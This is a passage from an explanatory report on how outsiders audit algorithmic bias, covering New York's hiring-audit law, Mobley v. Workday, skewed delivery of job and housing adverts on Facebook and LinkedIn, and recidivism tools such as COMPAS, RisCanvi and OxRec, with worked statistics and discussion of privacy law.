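Neither extreme is likely. However, 83% of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected were missing data on some applicants' race or sex, and several were missing it for far more applicants than they included. Where audits disclosed the number missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. That share fell to 28% when the team assumed that the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the included applicants.

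### What the published summaries leave out

The public sees only a summary because the law requires nothing more. The summary contains no individual records, and it may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. Wright and colleagues explain that the DCWP adopted this rule because results for small groups are statistically unreliable, though omitting very small groups can also protect privacy.

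Some summaries reveal little about the employer that published them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much of the data came from that employer. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data instead. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated scores for invented applicants and another whose test data produced the same selection rate for every group, so neither can show how the tool treats real people.

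Auditors may also struggle to detect bias. Most employers rent their tools from software firms, but the law places its duties on the employers, not the firms. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its hired auditor typically has direct access to the firm's training data or the inner workings of its tool. Zaccour and colleagues warn more generally that an organisation can claim to be transparent while releasing poor data that conceal disparities.

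### Why so few employers published an audit

In late 2023, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues searched 391 employers' websites as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the team had audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own use is covered, and outsiders cannot check that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered questions from Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply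 to them. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is hiding the result, an ambiguity the researchers call "null compliance".

There is some evidence that companies have hidden audit results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may consider publishing an audit riskier than withholding it, because a poor ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. The maximum penalty for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

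If employers tend to withhold bad results, the published ones will look too favourable. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, using a larger and later collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The figures differ partly because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one places it in the 53%. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for all hiring tools in use. The auditors interviewed thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule.

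### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also phoned test complaints in to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the DCWP.

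The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised demonstrations of the tools and better reviews of audits, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, conducts bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

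Relying on complaints makes little sense for a law like this, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know was used. Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the DCWP has a new commissioner (Sam Levine), more money, more staff and a data analysis division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, though most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service.

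### What the claimants in Mobley v. Workday have obtained

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that it would never publish. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023, job applicants allege that Workday's software discriminated against Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Employers use the software to find suitable candidates by comparing CVs with job advertisements.

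On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on what Workday had to disclose. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, describe the outcome:

| What the claimants requested | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused | Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied |
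| Data on people who applied to Workday's customers | Refused | The claimants had not shown that Workday controlled the data |
| Workday's own equal-employment filings with federal agencies | Granted | Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the filings may show what it knew about disparities |
| Applicants' names | No decision needed | The claimants had already said that they did not need names |

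The filings may help show what Workday knew, but they cannot show how its tools treated applicants to other companies. The customers' data could show this, but under Workday's contract each customer owns its own data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some customers that received subpoenas told the claimants to get the data from Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the parties to work this out.

The stated reasons for refusing the two most useful kinds of evidence were therefore legal privilege and lack of control, not privacy. The request for names came closest to raising a privacy question, and the claimants did not need the names.

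Workday says publicly that it tests its products rigorously to make sure they don't harm protected groups, but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not oblige Workday to disclose them. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias tests to keep them privileged. Privilege may encourage more testing, because a company can look for bias without creating evidence against itself, but it also lets a company advertise its tests while concealing the results. Beeler took into account that Workday had not given the data to a regulator, so a company may find it harder to claim privilege over an audit that the law requires it to submit.

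The case is still going ahead. In June 2026 District Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law, including for applicants outside the state. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, but dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian Americans because the claimants had not added it through the proper procedure. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes Workday's reply that its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age. This reply does not answer the claim about proxies, since a gap in employment can look like a fact about qualifications.

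More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age discrimination. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that there was no evidence its AI had scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also opposed the claimants' request to represent potentially millions of other applicants. The customers' records would probably show who received a score, so lack of access to them makes it harder to prove both bias and who was exposed to it.

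Private lawsuits matter more now that the federal government has pulled back from enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on discrimination at work, supported Mobley earlier in the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop enforcing civil rights law on the basis of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. Local Law 144 had relied partly on the prospect that the EEOC would act on bad results.

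### What a European employer could test

In the European Union, privacy law would limit such an audit from the start. New York's Local Law 144 takes its racial categories from a form that many American employers already file with the EEOC. An EU employer has generally had no comparable data to use, because Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of ethnicity data and applicants' consent is rarely valid. The employer could still calculate the ratios New York requires for women and men.

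Every impact ratio below 0.8 that Gerchick and colleagues found in the 116 New York audits came from a comparison by race, or by race and sex together. An auditor with the same data but no race column would have found no breach of the four-fifths rule in any of them.

Chance may explain part of this difference. A breakdown by race and sex produces many groups, some of them small, so at least one low ratio is more likely than in a comparison of two large groups. In 41% of the results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The others had no clear pattern. The figures also come from American employers, and do not measure how often European tools disadvantage ethnic minorities.

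An older British case shows the same problem in training data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its staff's past admission decisions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had done so. An EU employer that wanted to check its past hiring decisions before training a model could easily test for bias against women, but it would need data on ethnicity or migration background to test for bias against people with an immigrant background.

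Rejected applicants can request their own data under Article 15 of the GDPR, a right that Uber and Ola drivers have tried to enforce in court, but each applicant would see only the decision in their own case. Article 4a of the AI Act now lets employers test their tools with ethnicity data, but unlike New York's law, it doesn't require them to publish the results.

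## Why is bias in online advertising hard to check?

A woman who never sees a job advert doesn't know that she missed it, or that the platform showed it mostly to men, whereas an applicant rejected by Workday's software at least knows that the job exists. Researchers have still measured bias in advertising, mainly by buying adverts themselves. Others tried to collect adverts from volunteers' browsers, but Facebook objected on privacy grounds.

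### The advertiser's choice and the platform's choice

An advertiser first chooses an audience, such as all adults in Rotterdam. It can rarely afford to reach everyone, so the platform decides who in that audience sees the advert. Researchers call the first step targeting and the second delivery.

Bias in an advert's targeting is easier to find than bias in who sees it, because any advertiser can check which targeting options the platform offers. In 2016 ProPublica bought housing adverts on Facebook that excluded people with certain "ethnic affinities" (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, *Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). Facebook later settled several lawsuits by removing age, gender and postcode targeting from adverts for housing, jobs and credit. But an advertiser that targets women and men equally may still reach mostly men.

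This can happen because the platform holds an auction each time it has space to show someone an advert. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula used by Meta, Facebook's parent company:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the advert. Suppose an employer bids €10 per click and its advert has a quality score worth €0.05. The platform predicts a 2% chance that a particular man will click and a 1% chance for a particular woman. The advert's total value is €0.25 for him and €0.15 for her. If the best rival advert is worth €0.20 in both auctions, only the man is shown the job advert.

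Competition can also skew delivery. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an employer with a small budget will lose more of the auctions to show adverts to women. Ali and colleagues ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50, and the share of men in the audience fell from over 55% to under 45% as the budget rose.

Platforms argue that predicting relevance helps both users and advertisers. Corpus and Koenecke (2026) accept in *Into the Unknown* that equal delivery has a drawback when groups actually respond at different rates. The relevance argument is a good defence for showing hip-hop albums to people who like hip-hop, but it is weaker for jobs, because a prediction based on past clicks can keep a job's adverts away from people historically excluded from that job.

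To observe ad delivery directly, an outsider would need to know who was online, what rival advertisers bid and what the platform predicted about each user. Users' online activity and the predictions about them are personal data, and platforms treat advertisers' bids and their own algorithms as trade secrets. Advertisers receive only totals, which Facebook breaks down by age, gender and location, but not by race.

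### Buying adverts to test the platform

Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on Facebook adverts to separate the effects of Facebook's delivery from those of advertisers' targeting. They ran adverts for different jobs at the same time, with the same budget and audience, so that they all faced the same competition. Any difference in who saw the adverts had to come from how Facebook handled their content.

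The team measured race using North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's name, address and race. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. Facebook reported where people saw each advert, so the team could infer viewers' race from their location.

The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different images. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. The audience was over 72% Black for some housing adverts and 51% Black for others.

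The team also tested whether users' reactions caused the skew. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When they targeted all US users, men made up about 60% of the audience for the masculine pictures and about 45% for the feminine ones. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images automatically.

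Facebook could still argue that more men than women in the audience were qualified for lumber work. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this by comparing ads for pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different proportions of women. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The paper also compared software jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. It tested each pair on three audiences, on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

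On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that matched the existing workforces. The difference shrank when the team asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of finding likely applicants, but it remained significant in at least two of the three tests for each kind of job. The advertiser's goal can therefore increase the skew but does not fully explain it.

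On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and it went against the stereotype. With nine tests at the usual 5% level, there is about a 37% chance of at least one such result even if no bias exists. But LinkedIn's privacy rules also made bias harder to detect. LinkedIn did not report gender, so the team inferred it from the recipient's county, and LinkedIn hid the county if it contained two or fewer recipients. One test of the delivery jobs produced these counts:

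| Advert | Men | Women | County hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 332 | 806 |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 331 | 757 |

Where the county was visible, women made up 49.2% of the Domino's audience and 54.5% of Instacart's. The team used a z-test, which divides the difference between two shares by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women, p is their share in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. z is about 1.6, below the 1.96 needed for significance. A rule that hides small counts removed about 40% of the data in this test. If LinkedIn had revealed every county and the shares had stayed the same, z would have been about 2.1, and the team would have reported a skew. This does not establish that LinkedIn was biased, since the hidden recipients may have differed and the sales adverts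 in the same audience leaned away from the stereotype.

These experiments are several years old, but later ones have found similar problems. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extended the method to race and education. According to Corpus and Koenecke's summary of this kind of research, adverts for predatory colleges were more likely to reach Black users than white users.

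Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that used Google to advertise help for small businesses. The agency wanted to reach women and men equally, but between April and November 2024 its adverts went disproportionately to users whom Google labelled male.

Google labels some users' gender "unknown", often because it has too little data on them. An advertiser can correct a gender skew in its audience by running separate campaigns for women and men, but it then misses the unknown users, who may be more likely to be poor or non-binary. Corpus and Koenecke split the budget to include the unknown group. This reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting by gender alone, though nobody could check the gender balance within the unknown group.

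European researchers could repeat the gender experiments, but they have no public register of voters' race. Uploading a list of people sorted by ethnicity would also require an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

### Collecting adverts from volunteers' browsers

Researchers who buy adverts can see only how a platform treats their own campaigns. To study other advertisers' campaigns, New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the adverts they saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation of why they saw them. The project mainly studied political advertising, but the same method could show which job adverts reach women and which reach men, if volunteers agree to state their gender.

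Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut off their access to Facebook's own research tools. Facebook argued that the extension collected usernames, profile links and other data about people who had not installed it or consented. The researchers replied that the accounts belonged to advertisers, whose names were already public in the adverts.

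Facebook also cited its privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He also complained that Facebook had not consulted the FTC first. By then Facebook had conceded to *Wired* that the order did not specifically require the ban. Facebook said it was enforcing the rules of a privacy programme that the order did require.

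Facebook had a serious reason to be cautious. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users a personality quiz and told Facebook the data were for research. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected data on their friends. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people might have been affected. The scandal led to a $5 billion FTC penalty in 2019 and the stricter order that Facebook later cited against the Ad Observatory.

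The scandal showed that researchers can misuse data and that volunteers cannot consent on behalf of their friends. It is a good reason to inspect a tool's code and limit what the tool collects, but a weaker reason to ban Ad Observer, which was designed to collect adverts, not friends' profiles. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed Ad Observer's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends.

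AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, had a similar dispute with Facebook over Instagram, which Facebook owns. From 2020 about 1,500 volunteers installed an extension that recorded which posts appeared in their feeds. Early results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing more skin. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms of service, which forbid automated collection. It said the project also broke the GDPR, because the feeds contained posts by people who had not agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that it deleted those people's data as soon as it reached its server.

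AlgorithmWatch ended the project in July 2021 because it feared a lawsuit, though Facebook denied threatening one. Zaccour and colleagues cite the case as an example of corporate pressure stopping an audit altogether.

The GDPR argument was stronger here than the FTC argument was in New York, because other users' posts are personal data, and collecting them counts as processing even if they are quickly deleted. But a legitimate interest or a research purpose might have justified the processing, and no court or regulator ruled on the question. In both disputes, Facebook relied on its own terms of service and cited privacy law as a reason to enforce them, but no privacy authority had ordered either project to stop.

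### How Meta corrects the delivery of housing adverts

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its delivery of housing adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, and the parties settled at once. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. The settlement contains no finding that Meta was liable.

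The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience consists of people who match the advertiser's targeting and saw any advert on Meta in the past 30 days, weighted by how many adverts they saw. The actual audience is made up of those who saw this particular advert. "Variance" here is half the sum of the differences between each group's shares of the two audiences:

Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

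If the eligible audience is 50% men and 50% women but the actual audience is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 points. Meta then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to move the actual audience closer to the eligible one. Among adverts shown at least 1,000 times, Meta has to keep the variance by gender within 10 points for 91.7% and the variance by race within 10 points for 81%.

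Users state their own gender, but Meta estimates their race from surname and postcode. To protect privacy, it adds random noise to the counts for each group before its software uses them, and to the figures it reports. Every four months, the consultancy Guidehouse receives totals for each housing advert and recalculates the variance. Meta pays Guidehouse, but the Justice Department had to consent to its appointment.

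Guidehouse runs no test adverts and cannot look inside Meta's systems, so its check mostly confirms Meta's arithmetic. Meta has not told even Guidehouse how much noise it adds, so a discrepancy could come from the noise or from an error. Imana, Shen and colleagues question why Meta needs noise to protect the estimates of race, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate. The counts also depend on which adverts people saw, which outsiders don't know, so some protection is reasonable, but Meta could still publish the amount of noise.

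The same team did the first independent test of the system. They ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, one with the correction and one without, on audiences balanced by race and gender. Meta rejects undeclared housing adverts, so the team used adverts for other things, such as golf and hair products, and declared one of each pair as housing.

Without the correction, the variance by race exceeded 10 points in all 18 tests. With it, the variance fell below 10 points every time, and below 5 in 15 tests. The team could not see Meta's eligible audience, so they estimated its racial makeup from the average result of the corrected adverts, which tends to make those adverts look accurate. But their estimate of 42% Black users was close to the 43% they got from a separate calculation, based on how many of the uploaded people Meta had matched to accounts, so the finding that the system reduces racial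 skew is fairly convincing.

The benefits for users are less clear. Corrected adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and cost 12% more per 1,000 people reached. In several tests of the hair advert, both groups being compared saw it less. The team got better results by splitting the budget equally between separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Meta would have to do this itself, because it does not let housing advertisers target by race or gender.

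The settlement also counts how often Meta shows an advert, not how many people see it. An advert for a flat shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would get a perfect score for gender. And because the settlement counts every advert equally, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving out the largest 19%. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. There is no evidence that Meta has done either, but Guidehouse's check might not reveal it if it had.

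Meta voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, where it seems to do much less. When the team declared the hair advert as a housing advert, 43–44% of its audience was Black, compared with 60–65% with no correction. When they declared it as a job or credit advert, 55–60% was Black. This comparison used only one advert on three audiences, and Meta has published no targets for jobs or credit that would let anyone check further.

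The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Corpus and Koenecke still describe the system as operating in their June 2026 paper. Unless the court extended the agreement, Meta no longer has to run the system or pay for outside checks, and it is unclear whether it still does either.

### European rulings on job adverts

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's delivery of job adverts indirectly discriminated by gender. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, brought the case with the campaign group Global Witness, according to MediaLaws. Global Witness had bought test adverts in the Netherlands and five other countries. Facebook showed the adverts for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women.

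The claimants did not need Facebook's algorithm or any user's records, because Facebook tells every advertiser how many women and men it reached. Under EU equality law, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that it did not discriminate. Meta failed to prove this, KVIA reports, so the secrecy of its algorithm did not help it.

The institute held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent stereotyping (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The institute's rulings are not legally binding, but a court can take them into account.

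France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found indirect discrimination and recommended that Meta take steps to make its job adverts non-discriminatory, according to LexisNexis' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Global Witness had also brought this case, together with two French women's groups. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that Meta rejected the decision.

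Both cases concerned gender. A claimant who suspected ethnic bias could not have used the same evidence, because Facebook does not report its audience by ethnicity.

### What the EU's advert archives show

Since 2023 the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms and search engines to keep a public, searchable archive of their adverts. Article 39 requires each entry to include the advert's content, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached, with totals for each country where applicable. The entry must stay online for a year after the advert last appeared. It may not contain personal data about the people who saw the advert.

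Meta's archive also breaks down the reach of EU adverts by age and gender. An auditor can look up an employer's real adverts and see whether those for engineering jobs reached mostly men, without buying anything or installing an extension.

An advert archive is useful for finding suspicious cases, but it can't separate the causes of a skew in who sees an advert. Suppose an advert for engineers targeted everyone in Lyon and 75% of the people it reached were men. The archive doesn't show how many women in Lyon were online, what rival advertisers bid to reach them or how likely the platform predicted they were to click. Two adverts that ran at the same time with the same targeting allow a better comparison, but their budgets may have differed.

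The archives also omit ethnicity. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special category data, but delivery can still differ by ethnicity through proxies. Neither the archive nor the advertiser's report would show this difference. Researchers can apply for more detailed data under a separate part of the act.

Some advertising archives have lacked even the required information. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its archive omitted the content and topic of adverts and the name of whoever paid for them.

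## What did access to records reveal about recidivism and benefit-fraud scores?

American arrest records include race, unlike Facebook's reports to advertisers. Florida's public-records law let journalists obtain these records and each person's score from COMPAS, a tool that predicts recidivism. Their audit of COMPAS is the best-known audit of algorithmic bias. European auditors have studied similar scores, as well as models that select benefit claimants for fraud checks, usually with much less data.

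### How ProPublica audited COMPAS

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10, and Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and kept only the 11,757 assessed before trial.

To find out who had reoffended, the journalists then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county court's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The journalists counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They used the sheriff's classification of race.

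This left 7,214 people with a score and a full two-year outcome. The table shows the results for Black and white defendants, with medium and high scores combined as "higher risk".

| Group and outcome | Higher risk | Low risk | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, not rearrested | 805 | 990 | 44.9% |
| Black, rearrested | 1,369 | 532 | 28.0% |
| White, not rearrested | 349 | 1,139 | 23.5% |
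| White, rearrested | 505 | 461 | 47.7% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk COMPAS score. Almost half of the white defendants who were rearrested had been rated low risk, a larger share than among rearrested Black defendants.

The journalists needed defendants' names to link the scores to court records. If the sheriff had replaced the names with code numbers, nobody outside the sheriff's office could have made that link. The files that ProPublica published also contain defendants' names and dates of birth, so the audit compromised the privacy of people who had been arrested but not necessarily convicted.

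### Why both sides could be right

The table also supports the reply from Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, that the score was calibrated. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested.

The two findings are compatible because the groups had different base rates, meaning the share of each group that was rearrested: 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. A formula connects the measures:

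False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of higher-risk people who were rearrested, and FNR is the share of rearrested people whom the tool rated low risk. Suppose the tool were equally reliable for both groups, with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%. The false positive rates would then be:

- Black defendants: (0.514 / 0.486) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 42%
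- White defendants: (0.394 / 0.606) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 26%

Equalising the false positive rates would require changing the positive predictive value or the false negative rate for one group. All three measures can match across groups only if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no false positive errors. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues with showing that such fairness goals conflict.

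Auditors' limited access only partly explains the COMPAS dispute, although Zaccour and colleagues consider it the main cause of such disputes. More data could not have resolved the conflict between the two measures, because that conflict follows from arithmetic. Someone has to decide which error matters more, and in pretrial detention decisions there is a good case for giving most weight to false positives.

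Missing data did contribute to a second dispute, over whether race itself affected the scores. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, none of them about race. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe disclosed some of the factors in its formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary. The journalists also lacked defendants' answers to the questionnaire, so they used a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other respects. They found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with similar criminal histories, ages and later arrests.

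That estimate is weaker evidence than the false positive rates. The regression sorted people into only three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), although age was the strongest predictor of a higher score. If Black defendants tended to be younger within each band, some of the 45% could reflect age rather than race. An auditor with the formula and the defendants' answers could have checked this directly.

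Because ProPublica published its data, other researchers could find its mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* showed that the journalists had kept some reoffenders whom their two-year rule should have excluded. Correcting this lowered the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, but barely changed the false positive rates. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used the same data to test COMPAS for bias against Hispanic defendants, which the original audit had hardly explored.

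The data recorded rearrests as a substitute for new crimes, so neither the data nor the formula could show who had committed another crime. Singh and Castillo (2026) point out in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* that arrest rates often differ between groups. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the "rearrested" column is biased.

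### Secrecy in court

Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy of COMPAS after a Wisconsin judge referred to his high scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not contest the tool's scientific validity without knowing how it weighed his answers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records behind his score and that the judge had not relied on the score alone. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

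The Wisconsin court required a written warning to judges that the COMPAS formula is a trade secret and that some studies had raised questions about how the tool classifies minority offenders. But the warning does not help a defendant show that his own score is wrong. He can check his own answers for errors, but he would need other defendants' scores and outcomes to find out whether the tool treats groups differently.

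### Could anyone repeat this audit in Europe?

A European journalist would be very unlikely to receive the Broward County file. It combines names and criminal records with race, so Articles 9 and 10 of the GDPR would both restrict an outsider's use of it, even though Directive 2016/680 covers the police and courts that hold such records. But auditors have used other kinds of access to examine recidivism tools in Catalonia, the Netherlands and England.

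#### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. This algorithm combines up to 43 risk factors into a rating of low, medium or high risk, which judges see when they consider parole. *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) compares two audits that reached different conclusions.

The consultancy Eticas audited RisCanvi from outside. It interviewed inmates, lawyers and psychologists, and analysed what it said was the only public dataset, on about 3,600 people released in 2015. *Automating (In)Justice*, its report, concluded that RisCanvi did not meet the required standards of reliability and fairness. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, whose university team developed the tool, replied that it had changed substantially since 2015, which Eticas could not rule out with data that old.

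The Catalan justice department gave a second firm, Dribia Data Research, far more access. According to its *Informe Tiresias* (2024), the firm received prison assessments, records of later incidents, the non-public source code, and a version of the 2015 dataset with an identifier that linked people to their assessments. The code differed from the documentation, so an auditor who had only the documents would have tested a rule that the prisons did not use. One cut-off for predicting that an inmate would break the terms of a sentence was 0.97 in the software and 3.20 in the documentation.

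Dribia Data Research reported no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality, with a few exceptions. This conclusion depends on how the firm defined bias. It divided the error rate of a "protected" group, such as foreigners, by that of a reference group, such as Spaniards, and looked for cases in which the protected group fared worse. For general reoffending on the full assessment, foreigners' false positive rate was 0.56 times that of Spaniards, well outside the firm's tolerance of 0.8 to 1.2. RisCanvi therefore wrongly rated Spaniards as high risk about 1.8 times as often as foreigners.

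The audit also had no data on ethnicity, so comparing Spaniards with foreigners could not reveal bias against Spanish citizens from ethnic minorities, such as Roma.

To protect inmates, the firm converted their identification numbers into codes using MD5, a standard function, and described the result as anonymous. Under the GDPR the data were more likely pseudonymised, since anyone with a list of inmate numbers could apply the same function and match the codes. Journalismfund Europe's *Europe's Decision Machines* describes how journalists instead rebuilt RisCanvi from previously undisclosed technical details.

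The largest study, from June 2026, was by Singh and Castillo, who assembled records of 17,542 prison releases between 2010 and 2019. A return to prison does not always mean a new crime, because courts may take years to punish an old one. They therefore turned the legal definition of reoffending into a set of rules for labeling the records, and researchers at the justice department corrected samples of the results until the rules' labels agreed with their own.

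When tested on 1,881 people released in 2019, RisCanvi missed 84% of those who reoffended and wrongly flagged 5% of those who did not. Its accuracy was 71.5%, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been about 71% accurate. False positive rates differed by up to 7.5 percentage points between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, and the share of reoffenders missed differed by up to 15 points.

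With these records, Singh and Castillo could also build an alternative. They produced a pool of simple points-based models with similar accuracy and gave each person the lowest score that any of them assigned. The largest gap in false positive rates fell to 0.5 points, and the share of reoffenders missed fell to 31%. But the overall false positive rate rose to 28%. Among the people released in 2019, roughly 370 who would not have reoffended would be wrongly flagged, instead of 70.

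#### OxRec in the Netherlands

The Dutch probation service used OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024 to help advise prosecutors and courts. The formula and its weights have been public since 2019, but the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that the software had calculated the risk of reoffending incorrectly since its introduction in 2018.

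The programmers had swapped the formulas for people who had and had not been in prison, and had entered the wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571. The Inspectorate discovered this by reading the program and its version history, which outsiders could not see. It estimated that these errors and other flaws in how the service applied the tool put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending. Two-thirds of those ratings were too low. The estimate comes from a simulation of every possible combination of answers, so the share among real defendants may differ.

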